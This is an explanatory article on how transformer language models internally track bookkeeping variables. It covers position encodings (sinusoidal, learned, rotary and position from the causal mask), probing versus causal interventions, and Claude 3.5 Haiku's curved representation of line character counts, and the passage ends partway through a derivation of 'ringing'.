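# Bookkeeping in transformers: how language models track position, length, nesting and order

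## What a language model receives and what it must keep track of

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, almost all of which now use a 2017 design called the transformer.

To predict text well, a language model must keep track of its form as well as its subject. In an email wrapped at 70 characters, a line break falls where the next word would no longer fit. In a computer program, a closing bracket has to match the last bracket still open. Transformers compute and internally hold quantities such as the number of characters in a line and the number of open brackets. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have worked out how this happens in several cases. Much of the detailed evidence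 comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, and from open models of the Llama and Qwen families. Stronger models exist as of late 2026, and the details may differ in them.

### Text as a row of integers

A transformer receives numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. In *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, Willison (2023) ran a five-word sentence through the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives the integers he obtained and adds a character count for each token (␣ stands for a space).

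| Token | Integer | Characters | Characters so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 464 | 3 | 3 |
| ␣dog | 3290 | 4 | 7 |
| ␣eats | 25365 | 5 | 12 |
| ␣the | 262 | 4 | 16 |
| ␣apples | 22514 | 7 | 23 |

The model receives only the second column. The integers don't indicate the length of the strings they stand for. For example, 262 stands for a longer string than 464. Line breaks are integers too, so the model receives a line of text as a series of integers between two newline tokens, without the line's width or any word's column position. The number of tokens is not a reliable measure of the number of characters either. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the 28 letters of "antidisestablishmentarianism" split into five tokens under GPT-2's scheme and six under GPT-4o's.

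The transformer begins by looking up each integer in a table of vectors, the embedding table. Training sets the numbers in this table, and they come to encode some information about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa hold enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. This information is not stored in a simple form. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a linear classifier failed to extract characters from token embeddings, so the researchers used a non-linear one. A token's length seems easier to find than its spelling. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that the embeddings of Claude 3.5 Haiku vary in an orderly way with the number of characters in the token.

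The embedding of a token such as "␣dog" is the same wherever the token appears, so it can carry the token's length but not its column or bracket depth, which depend on everything that came before. The later layers have to compute column and depth.

### The parts of a transformer

After the lookup, each token position holds a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. This is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. A standard layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its effect as

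$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in place until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do little else than this, writing the negative of what they read and so freeing space.

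Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At every position $t$ a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to obtain a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $j$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $j$:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

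Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the function is the softmax. The head then adds $W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j} v_j$ to the residual stream at $t$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the computation has two separable parts. The query-key (QK) part, made up of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which positions the head copies from, and the output-value (OV) part, made up of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what it copies.

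The softmax makes the attention weights at each position positive and makes them sum to one, which has two consequences for bookkeeping. First, a head computes an average rather than a total. If its values are token lengths and it spreads its attention evenly over the sentence in the table, it returns the mean length, 4.6, and it would return the same number for fifty tokens with that mean. Computing a sum such as 23 takes further machinery. Second, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The weight often goes to an attention sink, which is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention regardless of its meaning.

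The sums in the formula run only over positions up to $t$. This restriction is called the causal mask, and programs apply it by adding minus infinity to the scores of later positions, which makes their weights zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one, and its vector stays the same whatever text follows. It is also the only position that every other position can attend to. The mask is the only part of the formula that depends on word order, and designers usually add position information separately.

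The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it several times longer, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. In Llama models, the middle step multiplies two different projections of the vector together, so the output can grow with the square of the input (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). An MLP cannot fetch information from other tokens, but it can combine quantities that attention heads have already brought to the same position.

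Before each attention or MLP block, a Llama-type transformer normalises the vector. The usual formula is $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\, h / \lVert h \rVert$, where $d$ is the number of entries and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the vector's length. For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) and (30, 40, 0, 0) both become (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Normalisation keeps only the vector's direction, so its length is a poor place to store a count. A single huge entry also shrinks all the others to almost nothing. For example, (3, 4, 0, 1000) becomes roughly (0.006, 0.008, 0, 2). Real models contain such outliers, which are known as massive activations.

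After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training has no separate objective for counting, so if a model learns to count, it does so because counting helped with prediction.

### Tools for finding a variable

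Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016 two groups, one led by Karpathy and the other by Li, inspected single neurons in recurrent networks, an older design, and found some that tracked line length, quotation marks or brackets. But single neurons proved unreliable as a unit of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers moved to features, which are directions in the space of activations. A sparse dictionary method learns a very large set of directions such that a sum of only a few of them approximates any given activation vector. A plot of how strongly a feature responds at each value of a quantity, such as a count, is called the feature's tuning curve, a term from neuroscience.

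The main advantage of sparse features is that researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work without them and made little progress. They had trained tests to detect a mixture of token position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly. Instead, it tracks the number of characters in the line and the line's width separately.

A linear probe is useful when the researcher already has a variable in mind. It is a simple formula, $w \cdot h + b$, whose weights $w$ and constant $b$ are fitted on examples to bring the result as close as possible to the variable's true value. The researcher then tests it on examples not used in the fitting. A probe may succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual guard against this,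 a control task that gives each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success is not evidence about the model.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows the shape of a representation. The researcher averages the activations for each value of a variable, then finds the few axes along which these averages vary most. For the counts 1 to 100, one axis would be enough to describe the averages if they lay on a straight line, while a circle would need two. A linear probe can fit well even when the values lie along a curve, so a good fit doesn't show what shape they form.

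Unlike these tools, ablation and patching change the model's activations. In ablation, the researcher removes part of an activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures the damage to the output. In patching, the researcher replaces it with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched a vision transformer trained to count objects in pictures. The model answered 2 for a picture of objects A and B, and 1 for a picture of A alone. When they put the middle-layer activation at A's place from the first run into the second, the answer changed to 2. A was present in both pictures, so the patched activation had carried some information about the total.

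### Readable and used

A probe can find a variable that the model does not use. Suppose a model's only job is to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. At the last word, its residual stream holds two numbers: $q$, which is 1 if the sentence began with a question word and 0 if not, and $n$, the number of tokens so far. The score for the question mark is $4q + 0n - 2$, and the model prints one whenever the score is above zero. "Where did the dog go" has $q = 1$ and $n = 5$ and scores 2. "The dog eats the apples" has $q = 0$ and $n = 5$ and scores −2. A probe for sentence length will be right every time because the residual stream contains $n$. But setting $n$ to 0 or 500 doesn't change the punctuation, while setting $q$ to 0 makes every question end in a full stop. The length might be left over from another computation in an earlier layer.

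In the invented model, the formula shows this. A real model has thousands of unlabelled entries, and only an intervention can show it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes read a linguistic property about equally well from models whose training task required it and models whose task did not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, into sparse features. Ablating the features that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped up to 27 per cent of the outputs. Ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. A model may also fail to use information that is present. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had given a wrong answer, and a probe on the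 final layer still recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time.

An experiment with brackets is close to the invented case. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets and found that a probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream. Removing the directions the probe had found barely changed accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Depth may still matter, since further tests on the queries and keys indicated that the depth information helps to direct that same attention link. The models are also tiny, with one head per layer, and each prediction depends on finding one earlier token.

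A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a variable plays no part in the answer. In Huang and Chang's vision model, a probe could barely read the count from the middle-layer activations that changed the answer when patched. In the final layers, a probe read the count from the same places with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching the activations there did not change the answer.

Ablation also has weaknesses. Other components may compensate for the removed one, making a variable that the model uses appear unused. The removed directions may also carry unrelated information, in which case the resulting damage is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. The most convincing experiments set a variable to a chosen value and check that the output changes as expected for that value, while predictions that do not depend on the variable stay the same.

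### Two kinds of bookkeeping

A bookkeeping variable is a quantity that a model tracks internally about the form of the text or the state of the computation, such as a count, position, depth or index. Here, a model counts as tracking a variable only if the variable affects what the model does, so a successful probe is not enough.

Most of the known examples are properties of the text, such as the number of characters in the current line, the number of tokens left before a target length, the number of open brackets, and whether an item came first or second in a list. Anyone can find the true value of each by counting, so researchers can measure the error in a model's internal estimate.

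Attention sinks and massive activations count as bookkeeping only in a wider sense, because they record no fact about the text that anyone has identified. Sun and colleagues find that massive activations produce nearly constant vectors at the tokens concerned, and describe them as working like "implicit parameters", as if they were part of the model's fixed settings rather than its processing of a particular text. Both are better thought of as structures that serve the computation. The distinction is not strict, since the heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the previous newline as a sink.

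Does anything in human thought correspond to these variables? Gurnee and colleagues observe that a person writing a birthday card can see when a line is full, almost without thinking about it. The model can't see the page and receives only a row of integers. For counts and depths, we can ask whether people track the same quantity without noticing, and whether brains represent it in a similar way. It is harder to say what the human counterpart of an attention sink would be, since sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one. Whether any of these variables counts as a concept depends partly on a separate dispute about what a concept is.

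## Where a token stands in the text

Without a causal mask or position encoding, a transformer computes the same vector for "today" in "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today", however many layers it has. The attention score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, and each head then adds up the weighted values, so reordering the words doesn't change the sum.

The causal mask breaks this symmetry, but only from the second layer on. The mask hides nothing from "today", so the first layer still returns the same vector there for both sentences. In that layer, though, "man" attends to "dog" and "bites" as well as itself in the first sentence, and only to itself in the second, so the second layer receives different vectors for "man". *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues with showing in 2019 that causal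 attention is sensitive to order in this way. The mask gives a direction but, according to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), not a fine measure of distance, which designers have mostly supplied themselves.

### A vector for each position

The original transformer of 2017 adds a second vector to each token's embedding, one that depends only on the token's position $t$. Its entries are sines and cosines:

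$$p_t = \left[\sin(\omega_1 t), \cos(\omega_1 t), \dots, \sin(\omega_{d/2} t), \cos(\omega_{d/2} t)\right], \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$$

Each sine-cosine pair behaves like a clock hand. The fastest hand goes round about once every six tokens and the slowest about once every 63,000, so together they give every position a different reading. Moving three tokens ahead turns each hand by the same angle wherever it started. And because $\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a-b)$, the dot product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between the positions:

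$$p_t \cdot p_j = \sum_i \cos\left(\omega_i (t-j)\right)$$

In a real head the learned matrices come between the two vectors, and the token embeddings $e_t$ and $e_j$ take part as well. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, expand the first-layer score into four terms. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, they are

$$q_t \cdot k_j = e_t^\top M e_j + e_t^\top M p_j + p_t^\top M e_j + p_t^\top M p_j$$

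The first term compares the two tokens and the last compares the two positions. The middle terms compare a token with a position, so a head can favour, for example, any comma near the start of the text. The sinusoidal code therefore carries both distance and absolute position.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models also add a vector for each position, but the numbers in it are learned during training. GPT-2 has 1,024 of these vectors, so it cannot process a text longer than 1,024 tokens. Training doesn't require neighbouring positions to have similar vectors, but the learned vectors still form a regular pattern. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied principal component analysis to the vectors of the smallest GPT-2, which have 768 entries each. Three dimensions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance, and in those dimensions the positions lay along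 a helix. He found a clear helix in eight of the nine GPT-2 models he examined, all except GPT-2 XL. In OpenAI's versions, the first hundred or so positions stray from the curve and lie further apart.

A human designer might have put the numbers 0 to 1,023 in a single entry of the vector, which would place the positions on a straight line. Yedidia left open why training doesn't do this. Readers of his post suggested that the reason is normalisation, which would collapse into a single point all positions marked off along a line from the origin. Gibson (2025) later found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first hundred tokens, which fits this idea. Neither post tests the explanation, for example by training a model without normalisation. The helix belongs to an older design, but a similar curve appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of characters in a line.

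### Neurons that respond to position

The added vectors feed into the MLPs, and some MLP neurons respond to little else. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) noticed neurons in the OPT models that were active only at the first few tokens, whatever the text. They then searched systematically for such neurons, using 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between position and whether the neuron was active. A neuron that fires at random half the time scores 0, while one that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores ln 2, or about 0.69. They kept every neuron that scored above 0.05.

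Some of the neurons they found are active only before or only after a certain position. Others switch on and off repeatedly as the text goes on. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters, ten of these oscillating neurons have nearly the same pattern, each shifted relative to the others, and together they cover all the positions. Such a set encodes absolute position fairly precisely, but it takes a long time to learn. The oscillating neurons were missing after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and present after 300,000.

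Oscillating neurons were the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. Larger models may instead spread position over many neurons, which a search through single neurons would miss. Mutual information also does not show whether later layers use a neuron's response.

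### Rotary embeddings

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models add no position vector at all. They use rotary position embeddings, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. Just before a head compares a query with a key, it rotates each of them by an angle proportional to its position. For vectors with two entries, a rotation by $\theta$ radians per token uses the matrix

$$R^{t\theta} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t\theta & -\sin t\theta \\ \sin t\theta & \cos t\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

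Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and two rotations in a row add their angles. The score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$ is therefore

$$\left(R^{t\theta} q_t\right) \cdot \left(R^{j\theta} k_j\right) = q_t^\top \left(R^{t\theta}\right)^\top R^{j\theta} k_j = q_t^\top R^{(j-t)\theta} k_j$$

The attention score depends on the two positions only through their difference. For example, if $q = k = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a query at position 7 and a key at position 5 are rotated to angles of 3.5 and 2.5 radians, and their score is $\cos 1 \approx 0.54$. At positions 107 and 105 the angles are 53.5 and 52.5, and the score is again 0.54. Each rotated vector still depends on its absolute position, which cancels only when the head takes their dot product.

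A real head has more than two entries, so it rotates each pair at a different speed. If the head has 128 entries and the speeds follow the usual formula $\theta_l = 10000^{-2l/128}$, with $l$ running from 0 to 63, one full turn takes about 6 tokens for the fastest pair and about 54,000 for the slowest. This mixture of speeds allows a head to pick out a particular distance. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads in Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that always look back a fixed number of tokens. Before rotation, the queries in such a head all point in nearly the same direction, and so do the keys. The meaning of the tokens hardly matters, and the score reduces to a sum of waves,

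$$\text{score}(t, j) \approx \sum_l A_l \cos\left(\theta_l (t-j) + \varphi_l\right),$$

in which the strengths $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ are almost the same for every token.

Suppose a head attends to the token three positions back, and its score is the sum of two waves of strength 1, with speeds 1 and 0.3 and phases that make both peak at a distance of 3. The score is 2 at that distance and 1.50 at distances of 2 and 4. At a distance of 9, the fast wave is close to its peak again, at 0.96, but the slower wave is at −0.23, so the total is only 0.73. The fast wave separates neighbouring tokens, and the slower one suppresses false matches further away. In real models, Cheng and colleagues found that high and medium frequencies produce the peak while low frequencies contribute little. The pattern persisted on randomly generated prompts, as expected if it depends on distance rather than meaning.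 Some heads in Qwen2.5-7B look back one or two tokens, others more than 500.

Cheng and colleagues also cite Barbero and colleagues, who found that Gemma-7B uses the high frequencies of its rotary embeddings for position and the low ones for meaning. Low frequencies suit meaning because they rotate slowly, which barely changes the match between a query and a key over short distances. Because a sum of waves can fall and then rise again, rotary embeddings don't guarantee that attention fades steadily with distance, although researchers have often assumed they do.

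Rotary embeddings act on queries and keys and add nothing to the residual stream. They help a head find the token three places back, but they give no position number to an MLP, which reads only the residual stream. If a model's computation depends on a token being the 40th, the model has to get that number some other way.

### Position from the causal mask

The causal mask alone is enough for a rough count of position. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without a position code. They compared the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model with learned position vectors reached 13.05, and the model with no position code reached 13.10. The best result, 12.51, came from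 ALiBi, a method that subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Models that see the text on both sides of a missing word have no causal mask, and removing their position code raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.

Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe on each layer to read a token's absolute position. In the model without a position code, the probes did no better than chance at the start of the network. Within four layers they were clearly better than chance, and by the middle layers they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors. The researchers conjectured that the model in effect counts how many tokens each position can attend to.

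Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer is enough to compute a token's position. In their construction, every text opens with a special marker token. All keys are identical, so a head at position $t$ gives each of the $t$ available tokens a weight of $1/t$. The value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, so the head outputs $1/t$. The MLP then converts $1/t$ to $t$. In later layers, a query containing $(1, -t)$ and a key containing $(j, 1)$ have the dot product $j - t$, so the head also gets the distance between the two tokens.

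The signal weakens quickly as the text goes on.

| Position $t$ | Weight on the first token, $1/t$ | Drop at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The weight falls by only about 0.0001 from position 100 to 101. The construction also assumes perfectly even attention, which a trained head will only approximate. If the weight on the first token is 1 per cent too high, the MLP will estimate position 100 as 99 and position 1,000 as 990, so the error in tokens grows with the length of the text. This agrees with the results of Haviv and colleagues' probe, which was accurate near the start and became less precise later on.

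A network can get a similar signal without a marker and even without training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors into a transformer with random weights and no position code, and a probe could still estimate position. Attention in an untrained network is almost even, so the output at position $m$ is close to an average of $m$ independent vectors, which varies less as $m$ grows. They calculated that each entry of the attention output has variance $d^2\sigma^4/m$, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the variance is about 0.094 at position 1 and 0.00094 at position 100. In a trained model, the lowest layer still followed this pattern closely, but the higher layers departed from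 it.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* attributes the position signal to the similarity of nearby embeddings. Such similarity can arise from simple averaging, because the average of the first 100 tokens and the average of the first 101 share 100 tokens. If the tokens are independent random vectors, the expected similarity between the averages of the first $m$ and first $n$ tokens, where $m < n$, is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. This is 0.995 for 100 and 101, and 0.32 for 10 and 100. Here too, neighbours late in the text are harder to separate than neighbours near the beginning, where positions 10 and 11 have a similarity of 0.95.

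It is less certain how much trained models use these signals. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a given token, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They took this as evidence that the model uses the position information it acquires. But shuffling also breaks up every phrase, so the result shows that word order matters, not whether the absolute count does. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns and found that models with no position code most resembled models that use a learned bias for each distance, which suggests that they use position mainly to track relative distance. Voita and colleagues trained a small model without a position code and found threshold neurons but no oscillating ones, as would be expected if the signal were coarse.

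A rough count might be an advantage on texts longer than those in training. On ten small reasoning tasks, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that models without a position code coped with longer inputs at least as well as those with any explicit code. They also trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on code, using 1,024 tokens at a time. On files of 2,250 to 2,500 tokens, all three had a perplexity of about 2.4 to 2.5 when given 1,024 tokens of context. At 1,400 tokens the rotary model had jumped to 155, while the one without a code stood at 2.2. At 1,800 tokens that model failed too, with a perplexity of 30. (Developers now extend rotary models to longer texts by changing the rotation speeds, usually with further training.)

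*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) identifies uses of position that carry over to longer texts. It considers an idealised training procedure for models with learned position vectors or none. It proves that models trained this way succeed on longer inputs if the task can be solved using only position vectors that repeat periodically and attention rules that depend on distance within a limited range. The guarantee does not cover tasks that can be solved only with exact distances across an arbitrarily long text.

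The mask also lets absolute position into attention in current models with rotary embeddings. The rotary score depends only on distance, but the softmax divides by a sum over all available tokens, and that sum has more terms at later positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the size of this effect. They first predicted a head's attention from distance alone, with a separate parameter for every distance. In the most affected heads, adding the two absolute positions explained a further 5 per cent of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B, 11 per cent in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24 per cent in Mistral-7B. In Llama, random tokens gave about the same average as ordinary text, so the effect doesn't come from the content.

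Removing the mask cut the effect to between 9 and 35 per cent of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the remainder to position information in the residual stream, part of which comes from the first token. This split is approximate, because removing the mask from a trained model also changes activations throughout the model. Nearly all of the effect occurs in the first 25 tokens, where one more term changes the sum substantially. A model with rotary embeddings can therefore detect that a token is near the start, but this source gives it little information about whether a token is the 800th or the 810th.

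### What token position leaves out

A token's exact position is not enough to determine many other facts about a text's form. It doesn't give the number of characters, since tokens differ in length, or the number of words, since "The dog eats the apples" and "antidisestablishmentarianism" each take up five tokens in GPT-2. It also doesn't give an item's place in a list, since the third item might begin at token 9 in a shopping list and at token 900 in a legal contract. Nor does it give bracket depth, which can fall as token position increases.

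Token position is also counted from the start of the text, while a word's column is counted from the last newline. To find the column, a model has to locate that newline and add up the lengths of the tokens since then. On the first line, token position can help with this sum. A head that attends evenly to all the tokens so far returns their mean length (4.6 characters for "The dog eats the apples"), and dividing that by the weight on the first token (0.2) gives the total of 23 characters. On the second line, an even average would include the first line's tokens as well, so the model needs a count that resets at each newline. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku builds one from the lengths of individual tokens.

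## How many characters are in the line so far

Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned books often break their lines at a fixed width, and even very small models learn to predict where the breaks fall. When Michaud and colleagues sorted the skills of a 70-million-parameter model into clusters, one of the top 400 clusters was predicting newlines in fixed-width text.

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line, in work first published in October 2025. They removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, always breaking at the last word boundary that fit. Wrapped at 40 characters, the Gettysburg Address begins with the line "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would make it 42. The prompt doesn't include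 the width, but by the third line the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. To do this, it needs to estimate the character count, which is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token.

### Ten features and one curve

The model has a good but inexact estimate of the character count. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with one probe for each count from 1 to 150, and its root mean square error was 5 characters. The linear probe's error would be similar if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Their variance would then be about 1,875, and the 1.5 per cent that the probe leaves unexplained would be about 28, which is a typical error of 5.3 characters.

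The linear probe's good fit doesn't show what shape the counts form. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average response of each feature in a sparse dictionary of 10 million features at each character count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each is active over a limited range that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges, so two features are active at once for most counts. For example, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the features separate 10 from 20 more sharply than 110 from 120.

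They then averaged the layer-2 residual stream at each of the 150 counts and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three dimensions and a more complicated twist in the other three. This is a feature manifold, a curve in activation space where position along the curve represents the value of a variable.

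The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing, which Gurnee and colleagues call feature-manifold duality. As a line grows from 45 to 55 characters, the first feature above fades and the second strengthens, so their weighted sum moves from the first feature's direction towards the second's, along a short stretch of the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. A researcher using the dictionary has to make sense of ten features and all their interactions instead of one curve, and the paper calls this extra effort a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly is simpler, but the researcher has to know which variable to average over.

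In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the division into ten features is not entirely arbitrary. Other researchers had worried that a larger dictionary would cut the curve into ever more pieces, because a curve has no natural dividing points. Some splitting does occur, though. Of three features that respond between about 20 and 45 characters, one responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line.

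### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this representation by removing it. At one early layer, they set to zero the part of the residual stream that lies in the main directions of variation between counts. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions raised the model's loss a great deal where the next token was a newline and hardly at all elsewhere. Predicting a newline depends on the count, so the increase is unlikely to come from losing unrelated information.

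A second experiment set the count to chosen values. The prompt was a text wrapped at 50 characters whose last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space would make 51, so the correct continuation is a newline. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

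$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers, at both the last token and "also". They set "also" to a count six characters lower so that the two positions agreed. Changing the activations only within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. Together with the ablation, this result meets the standard of evidence that the bracket-depth probe did not.

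### Why not a straight line?

Storing a count along a single direction, with position proportional to the count, would use the fewest dimensions, but it would make large neighbouring counts hard to separate after normalisation. The model must distinguish 149 from 150 as well as 1 from 2. If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to stand out from the noise, the vector for 150 must be much longer than the vector for 1. Normalisation then removes much of the spacing, since it keeps only a vector's direction. Suppose the count $n$ occupies one entry, and the rest of the vector has a fixed length of 50. The angle after normalisation is $\arctan(n/50)$. It changes by about 1.15 degrees between counts 1 and 2, and by about 0.12 degrees between 149 and 150. However far the line extends, its directions from the origin span at most 180 degrees.

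Representing the count along a straight line also limits what later layers can do with it. An attention head compares two quantities by taking a dot product. If each quantity is a single number, the dot product multiplies them and keeps growing with the count, so the head cannot produce a score that peaks when the count is close to the line width. If the quantities lie on curves instead, the head can rotate one set of vectors to line up with the other, which lets the score peak there.

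At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction at right angles to all the others. This would make every count perfectly distinct, but it would require 150 dimensions for one variable. It would also be fragile when the estimate is noisy, because an error of one character would produce a vector as different from the right one as an error of a hundred characters would.

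A curve in six dimensions falls between the two. All its points can have similar lengths, so normalisation does little harm, and nearby counts have similar vectors, so a small error has a small effect. A curve that bends more sharply can place neighbouring counts further apart in the same few dimensions.

### Where ringing comes from

The vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the gap between counts grows, their vectors point in partly opposite directions, then become mildly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear beside a sharp peak when a signal loses its high frequencies. They show that the same pattern appears when many distinct vectors have to fit into a few dimensions.

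To avoid having to deal with the ends of the line, their derivation places $n$ counts around a circle. Let $f(m)$ be the desired similarity between two counts $m$ steps apart, which is 1 at $m = 0$ and drops quickly to zero. The table of all similarities is the matrix $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$. Each row of this matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle. The eigenvalue of the wave that fits $r$ times is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ at that frequency:

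$$\lambda_r = \sum_{m} f(m) \cos\left(\frac{2\pi r m}{n}\right)$$

Vectors that reproduce $X$ exactly may need $n$ dimensions. With only $k$ dimensions, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. For a smooth peak these belong to the lowest frequencies. Five dimensions are enough for the constant term and for a sine-cosine pair at each of the two lowest frequencies, which gives the similarity

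$$f_5(m) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1 \cos\left(\frac{2\pi m}{n}\right) + 2\lambda_2 \cos\left(\frac{4\pi m}{n}\right)\right]$$

If the peak is very narrow, the three coefficients are almost equal. After rescaling so that each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, a circle of 150 counts gives these values:

| Steps apart | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
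| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.20 |

Without the high frequencies, the similarity can't drop straight from 1 to 0. It falls gradually, goes below zero and then rises again.

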